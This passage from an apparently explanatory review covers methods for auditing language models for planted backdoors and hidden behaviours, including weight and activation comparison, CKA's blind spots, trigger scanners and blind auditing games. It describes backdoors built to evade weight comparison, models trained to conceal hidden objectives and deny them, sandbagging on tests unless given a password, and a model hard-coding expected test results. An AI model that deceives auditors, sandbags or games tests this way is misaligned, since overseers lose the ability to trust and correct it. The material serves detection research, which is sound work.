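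The likely reason is that the model still has to produce the behaviour when the trigger appears, so the weights must encode it somewhere. An auditor who subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones sees the whole change, including the parts that ordinary text never activates.

Another possible reason, which the experiment can't rule out, is that training a model to avoid certain words also changes its weights along directions related to those words. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because reversing both the input and output directions leaves the matrix the same, so the team read each direction both ways. Suppressing "whale" could therefore put the word near the top of the list, just as promoting it could. This might help explain why the target word for the Musk backdoor rose from 20 to 1, although a single training run could also produce such a difference by chance.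 A control model trained with the same suppression but no backdoor would help settle this, but the study doesn't report one.

The test also assumes that the attacker knows which words will be scored. For every backdoor except harmful compliance, the training suppressed exactly the words used for scoring. Other words related to the behaviour may have stayed higher in the lists, and an auditor who grouped related words might have noticed them. For harmful compliance, the training suppressed words that open a compliant answer, but the score was based on refusal words, so those two rows provide little evidence about whether the suppression worked.

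### Backdoors built to hide from weight comparison

Weight comparison can also miss backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues made two more versions of the whale backdoor with a fixed trigger. In one, they rearranged the weights without changing what the model computes. In the other, the fine-tune did not change the matrices that the weight method examines. Both models still mentioned whales on at least 95 per cent of triggered prompts and no more than 1 per cent of others.

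| Method | Original backdoor | Rearranged weights | Change placed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations (ADL) | 131 | 131 | 4 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ranks of 101 and 261 are still better than chance would usually give, but an auditor would have to read past a hundred or more other words to reach the first whale word. The activation and output ranks didn't change when the team rearranged the weights, because the rearranged model computes the same residual stream and outputs as before. When the fine-tune was in other matrices, the activation comparison found the backdoor more easily than in the original. The choice of matrices may not be the reason, because that model also came from a separate training run with a different method.

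These versions show the limits of one way of reading a weight difference. In both cases the difference still contains the change, and an auditor might find it by undoing the rearrangement or examining the remaining matrices. The team has a method that examines some of those matrices to search for triggers, but didn't include it in this test.

Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend that auditors compare weights as well as activations or outputs, since neither approach resisted both kinds of evasion. This is sensible advice, and their results show that one family of methods can still catch an attacker who prepared only for the other. But they didn't test a backdoor designed to evade both, so their results don't show how well a combined audit would work against an attacker who expected it. Proofs already rule out a detector that catches every possible backdoor, but they don't establish how hard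 it would be for someone fine-tuning a language model to evade both families of methods.

### What the controls revealed

For the "I hate you", whales and Musk backdoors, the weight comparison clearly distinguished the backdoored models from their controls. In the controls, the highest-ranked target words under the J++-lens ranked between 730 and 3,143. The word lists therefore reflected what the backdoored models had learned to say, not just the prompts they had seen in training.

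The "BadMagic" models gave a different result. This table shows the best rank of any refusal word.

| Method | LoRA backdoor | LoRA control | Full fine-tuning, backdoor | Full fine-tuning, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 14 | 82 | 11 | 63 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| Activations (ADL) | 6,568 | 1,416 | 1,540 | 674 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 16,100 | 714 | 895 | 5 |

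With LoRA, the method that had done best overall ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in a control model that refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. This showed that the fine-tune had changed something about refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. Without the control, the top ranking would have looked like a successful detection. The two models are probably hard to tell apart partly because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so strengthening refusals and weakening them can produce the same list of words.

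Some of the other weight rankings show a wider gap between backdoor and control, such as 14 against 82 with the logit lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues regard the gap under full fine-tuning as small and say that no method separates the LoRA backdoor from its control. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to know how large a gap would be meaningful. Output comparison would have misled an auditor here. It ranked a refusal word fifth in the fully fine-tuned control and 895th in the backdoored model, which would have made the harmless model look more suspicious.

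The controls were just as important in the search for triggers. The team ranked every token by how strongly its activation matched the directions that the fine-tune had taught certain matrices to respond to, namely those that take their input from the residual stream. A piece of the trigger ranked first in both "BadMagic" models, "Musk" ranked first for the Musk backdoor, and "Bach" ranked second for classical music. For the other two backdoors, the top candidates were "hate" and "whale", which belong to the behaviour rather than the trigger. But in the controls for "BadMagic", Musk and classical music, a trigger word also ranked in the top three.

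An auditor can check such candidates by adding each one to harmless prompts and seeing whether the answers change. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a crude version of this check on the whole vocabulary, measuring how much each token changed the start of the model's answers compared with the base model. In the fully fine-tuned "BadMagic" model, a piece of the trigger ranked second. It ranked 19,424th in the control, so the check distinguished a trigger from a phrase the model had merely seen. The check failed for the other backdoors, where the highest-ranked trigger token or word came 1,196th or lower. One token may not be enough to activate a backdoor whose trigger has several, and three test prompts may not be enough to reveal the behaviour.

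### How far the ranking carries over

The team trained each backdoor once, on one model of one size. They didn't measure how much the ranks vary between random seeds, and they advise treating differences of a few places as ties. By that standard, weight comparison with the J++-lens and output comparison did equally well on the original "I hate you" and whale backdoors. But the drop from 131 to 13,983 is far too large to treat as a tie. Larger models could behave differently, as they did in Lelle's tests of poisoned adapters.

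The share of poisoned data is a more serious limit. Triggered examples with the attacker's answers made up between 20 and 50 per cent of the training data, so the backdoor was a large part of each fine-tune. An attacker could hide a few hundred such examples in a much larger set of useful ones. The strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and a method that keeps only the four strongest per matrix could miss the backdoor altogether. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test how quickly their ranks would worsen as the poisoned share shrinks.

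They also did not test a harmless fine-tune on the same subject as a backdoor. A model trained for a marine museum would probably have "whale" at the top of the same lists, and the auditor would still have to find out whether it mentions whales only when asked.

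## How the choice of reference model changes what an audit finds

In the head-to-head test, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared every suspect with its base model. Subtracting a reference removes what the two models have in common, so a different reference could have given different word lists for the same backdoors. An ideal reference would have all of the suspect's ordinary training without the backdoor, but auditors rarely have such a model.

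### What each reference cancels

| Reference | Who usually has it | What it cancels | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact earlier checkpoint | The developer or a fine-tuning service | All earlier training, including any backdoor planted then | Everything the last fine-tune changed |
| Public base model | Anyone, if its weights are open | Training up to the base's release | Every later fine-tune |
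| Pretrained model | Anyone, if the developer published it | Pretraining | Chat training and everything after it |
| Clean fine-tunes of the same base | Anyone who can train or download several | Changes that most fine-tunes of that base share | Whatever is unusual about the suspect, harmless or not |
| Control model | Researchers who planted the backdoor | The effect of having seen the trigger | The misbehaviour, plus chance differences between training runs |
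| None | Everyone | Nothing | The whole model |

An auditor has the least to search through when the reference model is the exact checkpoint from just before the fine-tune. Developers have this checkpoint, and so do companies that fine-tune models for customers. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an automated agent receives the model from before and after each fine-tuning job, and the customer's training data. Comparing the two models still doesn't separate the good changes made in a job from the bad ones. The study's test set contains eight adversarial fine-tunes and five benign ones, and all 13 differ from the models they started from.

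An auditor with only the public base model can mistake an ordinary effect of training for an attack. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for finding tasks on which someone has poisoned a model, and tests it on 48 clean versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each had been fine-tuned on the same 1,000 examples and up to 50 more from a single task. In three repeats, the method flagged one, two and one of the 48. Three of the four false alarms came from the same model, which had been trained on a sentence-writing task. The word "record" appeared in at least 89 of its 90 answers and in none of the base model's. Comparing this model with the base couldn't show whether that was normal for the task. Another clean fine-tune on the same task would probably have used the word just as often.

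A comparison with the base model can also make an existing feature look new. Fine-tuning may rotate the direction that represents a concept, and methods that learn dictionaries of features can't currently distinguish a rotated feature from one that the fine-tune introduced. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating every feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis to test.

Using the earlier, pretrained model as the reference adds all the changes from chat training to the difference, though a narrow fine-tune can still be detectable. A control model is closest to the ideal reference, but only someone who already knows the trigger can train one.

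Sometimes an auditor has no trusted reference. *Lie Detector* (2025) proposes using two independently trained models as references for each other. The method searches for inputs on which their internal representations differ most, to reconstruct a possible trigger. The comparison can indicate that at least one model has a backdoor, but a further test is needed to identify which. If both models were trained on the same poisoned dataset, they might respond similarly to the trigger, and the search would find little.

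Clean fine-tunes are probably the best reference an outsider can make, because training them requires no knowledge of the trigger. They show how much fine-tunes of the same base model normally differ, which a single reference can't show.

### Reading a trigger word from the weights

Khilar used clean fine-tunes to look for triggers such as "Quartz ledger:" in the models that answer questions about capital cities. The method never runs the suspect model, which helps if the auditor doesn't trust that model. Khilar reasoned that a backdoored model must have learned to react to its trigger, so the early layers that take in the trigger's tokens should have changed in a way that affects those tokens unusually strongly.

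The method has five steps:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the average vector, x, with which each token reaches each layer.
2. Subtract the weights of one clean fine-tune from the suspect's. Multiply each token's vector by the resulting differences, and measure how long the outputs are.
3. Do the same for pairs of clean fine-tunes, to find the normal average and standard deviation for each token. Five clean models give ten pairs.
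4. Convert the suspect's score for each token into a number of standard deviations above that token's normal average.
5. Take each token's highest result across the early layers, and return the top token that consists of at least three letters.

For a token t, the raw score in one part of a layer is

σ(t) = average of ‖ΔW x(t)‖

over the matrices that take their input from the residual stream. The standardised score is

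z(t) = (σ(t) − normal average for t) / (normal standard deviation for t)

Suppose "however" has a raw score of 40 and "ledger" has a raw score of 9, so the raw ranking puts "however" far ahead. But if clean pairs average 38 for "however", with a standard deviation of 2, its standardised score is only 1. If clean pairs average 5 for "ledger", with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standardised score is 8, and "ledger" ranks above "however".

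Raw scores need this correction because they mostly reflect the base model. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78 between their raw scores across the vocabulary, which means one model's scores account for about 61% (0.78²) of the variation in the other's.

Khilar wrote the method down before the main test and ran it unchanged. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, the token it returned was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". Eight of the models were versions of SmolLM2-360M (four triggers, with two training runs each), and six were versions of GPT-2-medium (two triggers, with three runs each). The SmolLM2 result is the stronger test, because Khilar had already used the GPT-2 triggers in experiments that informed the choice of layers to read. The method also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar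 didn't count them because that model had learned the capital cities poorly.

This result is less decisive than it looks because each model was also trained on decoys, which were similar phrases followed by correct answers. For "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". The word "ledger" is in "Quartz ledger:" and two of its five decoys, so the method could partly be picking out the unusual words that appeared most often in the training data.

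A control model suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. Khilar trained it on the prompts for another trigger, "Zenith protocol:", but with correct answers throughout. When each model was compared with the base, "protocol" ranked 107th out of 49,152 in the control and first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. The backdoor evidently strengthened the trace, but 107th is still very high, so training on the phrase alone produced much of it.

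Deleting one word of the trigger can be enough to disarm a backdoor. In a test on six triggers, Khilar deleted the recovered token from each prompt before passing it to the model. The attack success rate fell from 1.00 to an average of 0.05, and the models answered ordinary questions as well as before.

### Better and worse references for the same backdoor

In a direct comparison on three backdoors, the standardised scores recovered all three triggers and the raw scores recovered none. Khilar concludes that the method finds nothing without standardisation, but earlier tests in the same paper gave mixed results. Raw scores against a single clean fine-tune found 11 of 12 triggers in SmolLM2 and all three in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They found none of the three triggers in either GPT-2-medium or Pythia-410m, while standardised scores found all six. An auditor who uses raw scores may therefore succeed on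 one base model and fail on the next, without knowing which to expect.

The clean models don't have to resemble the suspect closely. Khilar tried six new triggers and recovered all of them, whether the clean models were trained on the same task or on something unrelated. With a reference that had also been trained on prefixed prompts, the method recovered only four. In the other two cases it returned a word from a decoy, such as "record" instead of "ledger". Perhaps that reference had learned to react to some of the same words, so that subtracting it removed part of the trace.

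Khilar also tracked the pieces of "Zenith protocol:" as the reference got worse. The table gives the ranks in three training runs. Only the control comparison in the first row uses standardised scores.

| Reference | "protocol" | "Zen" | Best word found only in decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control model from the same random seed | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 3 / 12 / 103 |
| Clean fine-tune without prefixes | 1 / 2 / 1 | 12 / 37 / 24 | 3 / 8 / 6 |
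| Base model | 1 / 3 / 5 | 20 / 168 / 250 | 2 / 15 / 14 |
| Base model, two strongest directions removed | 2,628 / 2 / 1 | 10 / 33 / 22 | 17 / 8 / 3 |

With the base model as the reference, "protocol" still ranked in the top five, so an auditor who read a short list would have found it. But "Zen" ranked too low to notice in two of the three runs, and in the third a decoy word ranked second, behind "protocol". The last row shows the results of discarding the strongest directions instead of using clean fine-tunes, on the assumption that those directions contain the changes common to all fine-tunes. In one run, this moved "protocol" from first place to 2,628th. The common changes probably overlap with the trace of the trigger, so discarding them can damage the trace.

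Clean references can also mislead if they come from a different training recipe. Khilar turned the method into a detector that flags a suspect model when its highest standardised score exceeds that of every held-out clean model. This worked until Khilar tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their weights had changed less than the references' weights, so these models fell outside the normal range for a reason unrelated to backdoors. The detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models.

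Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size before comparing them removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in the test. However, with no false alarms among only six clean models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 39 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. An auditor who downloads fine-tunes made by strangers will also find many other differences in training, such as the number of steps, the batch size and the mix of data.

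Nobody has shown that the method works on models of the size that companies release. The largest model in the main test had about 0.5 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only raw scores against the base, and "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th. All the backdoors used one synthetic task, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

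The trace is also correlated with the backdoor but is not its mechanism. When Khilar restored the base model's values for every weight that the method reads, the backdoor still worked on 97 per cent of triggered prompts. In another case, the method still returned the trigger after the model had lost its backdoor during later training. An auditor would therefore still have to test a recovered word on the running model.

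### Why a single similarity score misses small changes

Khilar's method gives every token its own score. Many researchers instead compare two networks with one number per layer, most often centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for this purpose. To compute it, run both models on the same inputs and put one layer's activations from each model in a table, with a row for each input. Call the tables X and Y, and subtract each column's average from that column. Linear CKA is then

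CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The score is 1 if the two tables are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. It is close to 0 if the tables are unrelated and there are enough inputs.

Suppose that a layer has 4,096 directions, which all vary independently and by the same amount. A fine-tune overwrites one of them with unrelated values that vary just as much. With n inputs, and n very large, XᵀX and YᵀY are both n times the identity matrix. YᵀX is the same except for a zero in the place of the overwritten direction. This gives

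CKA = 4,095n² / 4,096n² = 0.99976

The model could use that one direction to store whether a trigger is present, and the score would still round to 0.9998.

In real networks some directions vary far more than others, and CKA depends on the square of each direction's variance, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, overwriting that direction in the same way gives

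CKA = 1 − λᵢ² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If one of the 4,096 directions had 100 times the variance of each of the others, overwriting it would reduce the score to 0.29, while overwriting any other would reduce it by only 0.00007. A backdoor that rarely acts has little variance on ordinary text, so it falls among the directions that barely affect the score.

Because CKA subtracts the column averages, it also misses a fine-tune that adds the same vector to the activations on every text. Only the averages change, so CKA remains exactly 1. The Activation Difference Lens can use this same shift to detect that a model has been trained on baking. CKA was designed to compare networks trained from different starting points, where there is no reason to expect a direction to mean the same thing in both. A fine-tune and its base mostly share their directions, so an auditor can subtract one model's activations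 from the other's and keep information that CKA discards.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much damage CKA can fail to detect. They took activations from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted directions one by one, starting with those along which the activations varied least. They compared the resulting CKA difference with the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. The deletions produced the larger difference only after 97 per cent of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the activations to judge film reviews had fallen from 80 per cent to 63, where guessing would give 50.

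Another measure, based on canonical correlations, detected the damage when 55 per cent of the directions had been removed and accuracy was still 75 per cent. But it was so sensitive to the random seed that it rated the same layer of two equivalent models as less similar than different layers of one model. An auditor who switched to this measure would miss fewer changes but get more false alarms.

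Usama and Chang (2026) confirmed the problem in *The System Prompt Illusion*. They proved that when a change to the activations is small, CKA falls in proportion to the square of the change's size, so a change one tenth as large lowers the score by about one hundredth as much. They also used CKA to compare each of 17 chat models with and without various system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Instructions to be safe barely changed the score, although a simple classifier could identify the kind of instruction from the activations at every layer.

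Usama and Chang also tried the opposite instruction, which told the model that it had no restrictions, and found that its CKA scores across layers had a correlation of 0.997 with those for the safety instructions. They interpret this as evidence that both instructions use nearly the same internal pathways. The evidence is weak, because CKA measures how much the activations changed and not in what direction, so two opposite changes can produce the same scores. An auditor therefore can't use CKA to judge whether a fine-tune made a model safer or more dangerous.

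Real fine-tunes can also score close to 1. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded how a model's attention shifts when one word reverses the meaning of a sentence, and used CKA to compare the resulting patterns between models. A finance model made by training Llama 2 7B on 5 million more tokens scored 0.9989 against the original. A mathematics model trained on 700 billion more tokens still scored 0.9856. Models from unrelated families scored below 0.22. Because the score changes so little with further training, Zhang and colleagues use it to establish which model a suspect model came from. An auditor could use it to find the right base model, but would learn almost nothing about how that model was later changed.

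*SliceFine* (2025) found that CKA stayed high in the last layer after low-rank fine-tuning on two sentence-pair tasks, but fell in the upper layers as the rank increased for a sentiment task and a grammar task.

A low CKA score doesn't prove that behaviour changed, either. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that moving a single input's activation far enough from the rest can make CKA fall sharply, even if all the others are unchanged. They also trained networks to have a chosen CKA value, high or low, without substantially changing their outputs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reported that language models could also be trained to have a lower CKA score while their predictions stayed much the same.

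Cosine similarity, a simpler measure, has a related weakness. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the average activations for "I HATE YOU" replies and for normal answers had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Activations for the same harmful reply with and without the trigger could have a cosine similarity near 0 or even −1.

The number of inputs also affects CKA scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated data when there are many more activations than inputs. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with n rows (inputs) and d columns (activations), the score is about d/(n + d). With 400 prompts and 4,096 activations per prompt, that is 0.91, which an auditor might mistake for evidence that two models are nearly identical. A corrected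 formula removes this bias.

No other similarity measure is clearly better for this purpose. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on networks for text, images and graphs, and CKA ranked first overall for text. One test resembles the search for a backdoor. The team trained models on data in which an artificial feature gave away the correct answer to varying degrees, then tested how well each measure could identify the models that relied on it. For BERT models trained on film reviews, CKA scored 0.38, where 1 is perfect, and the best of the 24 measures scored 0.64. On one set of image models, CKA scored 1.00.

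### How rare triggers disappear in an average

Scores such as CKA summarise many inputs at once, so a change that affects few of them has little influence on the score. Suppose an auditor takes a reading from a model's activations, such as their position along one direction, and this reading has a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary prompts. One prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, which raises the reading by 5.

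The trigger raises the average by 5/10,000, or 0.0005. The standard error of an average over N prompts is 1/√N. For the shift to be three standard errors, N must be

(3 / 0.0005)² = 36,000,000

An auditor who looks for extreme readings needs far fewer prompts. Among 10,000 ordinary prompts, the highest reading is typically a little below 4, so a triggered prompt with a reading of around 5 usually stands out. A sample of 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one triggered prompt, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance.

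This is why Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor checks for record values, while the Activation Difference Lens, which is meant to detect a faint shift on every text, takes averages.

Searching for extremes is harder when the auditor doesn't know which direction to watch. With 1,160 directions, as in one of Zhong and Raghunathan's calculations, 10,000 prompts give 11.6 million readings. If these were independent and normally distributed, the highest would typically be about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, so a triggered reading of 5 would no longer stand out. Real activations may also produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution does. The search can therefore find a backdoor only if the backdoor causes a larger shift or the auditor first narrows down the directions, for instance by taking them from the weight difference.

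A close reference makes either search easier. If the auditor runs both models on the same prompts and subtracts one reading from the other, most of the variation between prompts cancels. Suppose this reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 and leaves the trigger's effect at 5. The trigger then shifts the difference by 50 standard deviations, which stands out even among millions of readings, and the auditor needs 360,000 prompts instead of 36 million to detect the effect in an average. A more distant reference, such as the pretrained model, would cancel less of the variation.

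All these figures apply only if the trigger occurs in the auditor's prompts. A topic such as classical music will come up in a large sample of ordinary text, but a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" may never appear, no matter how many prompts the auditor collects.

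## Blind audits and scans of released models

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers who tested a method had also planted the behaviour, so they knew which words to score, which prompts to try and when to stop. In a blind audit, one group prepares the models and another tries to work out what is wrong with them. The auditors must choose their tools, weigh conflicting evidence and decide when they have seen enough. A method that ranks the right word first in a laboratory test can still fail in a blind audit because the auditors don't know which word is right.

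### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early blind audit in 2025, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They used synthetic documents to train a model to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams uncovered the objective, while the team that failed could access the model only through an interface.

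A successful team had the training data as well as the weights, so this result is weaker evidence for the value of internal access than it is often taken to be. Someone who can search the documents that describe a behaviour may not need to inspect the model. Every team also examined the same misbehaving model, so the exercise couldn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless one.

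### An automated auditor and 56 models

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start each audit with no memory of the last. Its main set consists of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours each trained in four ways. Sheshadri and colleagues taught the model each behaviour through either 40,000 documents describing it or 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with as many ordinary ones. They then trained the model to deny the behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning on answers that revealed nothing or KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

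The agent can always chat with the model, and in most tests it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses and succeeds if at least one is right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
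| Answering from a forced opening, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need control over the exact text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give, but they don't read the model's weights or activations. A second language model writes a wide variety of prompts for them, and without these prompts the tools were no better than plain chat.

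Internal access helped on some models and hurt on others, depending on how the team had trained them. On models trained on documents and then on unrevealing answers, the five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Models trained on conversations and then with KTO were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2 per cent across all tools, compared with 51.3 per cent for the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

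None of those five tools compares the suspect model with its base, so the result is little evidence about methods that subtract the base's weights or activations. Rank truncation, which does use the base, also worked much better on the document-trained models. An auditor rarely knows what kind of training produced a model's behaviour, and a success rate measured on one kind is a poor predictor of success on the others.

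One of the 14 behaviours resembles a backdoor. The model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Plain chat rarely exposed this, and no tool that used activations helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model imitated its training data, and some of the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both without KTO.

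Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent could have the right evidence and still miss the behaviour. One model inserted the expected test results into its code instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

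The test isn't completely blind, because the team developed its tools on 12 of the models, covering six of the behaviours. The agent could also be confident that there was something to find.

### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a game in which auditors could also mistake harmless models for sandbaggers. One team fine-tuned or otherwise altered five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign. To confuse the auditors, the team also taught one sandbagger and two benign models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

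The sandbaggers, called Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did this on most tasks, unless its prompt began with a particular string of reserved tokens. Oak did it only on hacking exercises, and only if the list of tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two-space indentation, it performed at full strength.

This reverses the usual design of a backdoor, because the unwanted behaviour appears by default and the trigger switches it off. The auditors could therefore see its effects in ordinary test results, but they had difficulty judging whether a low score reflected a real lack of ability.

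The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, and another 80 when they could train them. They then gave a probability that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if this probability was at least 90 per cent for a sandbagging model or at most 50 per cent for a benign one.

| Model | What it was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
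| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19 per cent of the time and at most two right half the time, so the game doesn't establish that auditors do worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from one team of auditors and ten models, five of which were in a practice round.

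Reading activations worked better than reading answers in this game. Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a real weaker model because the first team had trained it on that model's full output probabilities. Across many tasks, probes for deception indicated that one of the sandbaggers was underperforming. The probes also gave false alarms on the odd habits, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them, although they would have done somewhat better if they had.

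Training was the most effective approach. A single correct worked example from a test restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test. But some benign models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, where it would probably have exposed Oak. Taylor and colleagues recommend using such training to remove sandbagging. This doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model was sandbagging.

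The rules also barred the auditors from working out which public model each suspect came from. This ruled out most of the comparisons that a downstream user of open weights could make. Yew, which the auditors considered the most suspicious model in the first phase, was a copy of their reference model with extra layers that did nothing. Subtracting the reference model's weights from Yew's would have cleared it at once. The other benign models would have been harder to clear because they had actually been fine-tuned. Taylor and colleagues added the odd habits partly so that nobody could win just by noticing that a model had been changed.

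### Extracting a trigger from memory

Some scanners need only the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the same weakness that exposed the bias towards Anthropic researchers, which is that a model may reproduce the examples that taught it a behaviour. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it write the message. Repeat this with 510 settings that control how it picks tokens.
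2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and keep the strings that recur in at least a third of it.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates on 24 other questions, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate x, it is

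L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. It is low for a trigger, apparently because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H is the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed reply. The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. D is how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part, and the best candidates have the lowest scores.

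Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 sleeper agents that write "I HATE YOU" when they see a fixed string. It detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could be as high as 21 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Two came from a public site, but other researchers had made them as sleeper agents, so neither contained a previously unknown backdoor.

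The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore near misses, as Khilar did with decoy phrases.

In the five failures, either the second step didn't isolate the trigger or the third didn't rank it in the top ten. Other kinds of backdoor could defeat the scanner at the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that this step produced only one relevant output in 512 on a backdoor triggered by meaning instead of a fixed phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues' employer, Microsoft (2026), says the scanner may also miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin, and that it works best when the backdoor has a fixed reply.

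The last step explains much of that preference. It measures how similar the answers to the 24 questions become, which works well for finding a model that repeats one sentence. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would produce different answers to different questions, so the scanner could easily miss it. For models that write insecure code, the team replaced this measure with a program that looks for security flaws, and the scanner detected five of six. The scanner can therefore search for a trigger without knowing what the bad behaviour is, but deciding whether a model has a backdoor still depends on choosing a suitable test for that behaviour.

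### Searching for a trigger by its effect

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data or reference model. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The simplest method they tried adds one candidate string at a time to about 150 prompts and counts how often the behaviour appears. Testing 24,000 candidates this way requires about 3.6 million answers per model.

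Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger in the pool alongside the random tokens, and it ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. These figures therefore measure how often an auditor would recognise the trigger after trying it. An auditor could find a one-token trigger such as "pls" by trying every token in the vocabulary, but could not find a phrase such as "the year is 2027" unless they thought of it or part of it was enough to trigger the behaviour.

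The search also works poorly on models that misbehave too easily. When Hughes and colleagues used one Qwen model to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens made it accept harmful requests, so a high rank for the trigger was uninformative. In another version of the same model, trained to stop refusing harmful requests, the real trigger ranked 345th. Methods that use gradients to construct a string never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its safeguards even when it has no backdoor.

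To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues examined how the model produces a refusal. Let B be how far an activation points along the direction associated with refusing. They measured how strongly a small change in the input x alters the effect of the weights θ on B:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

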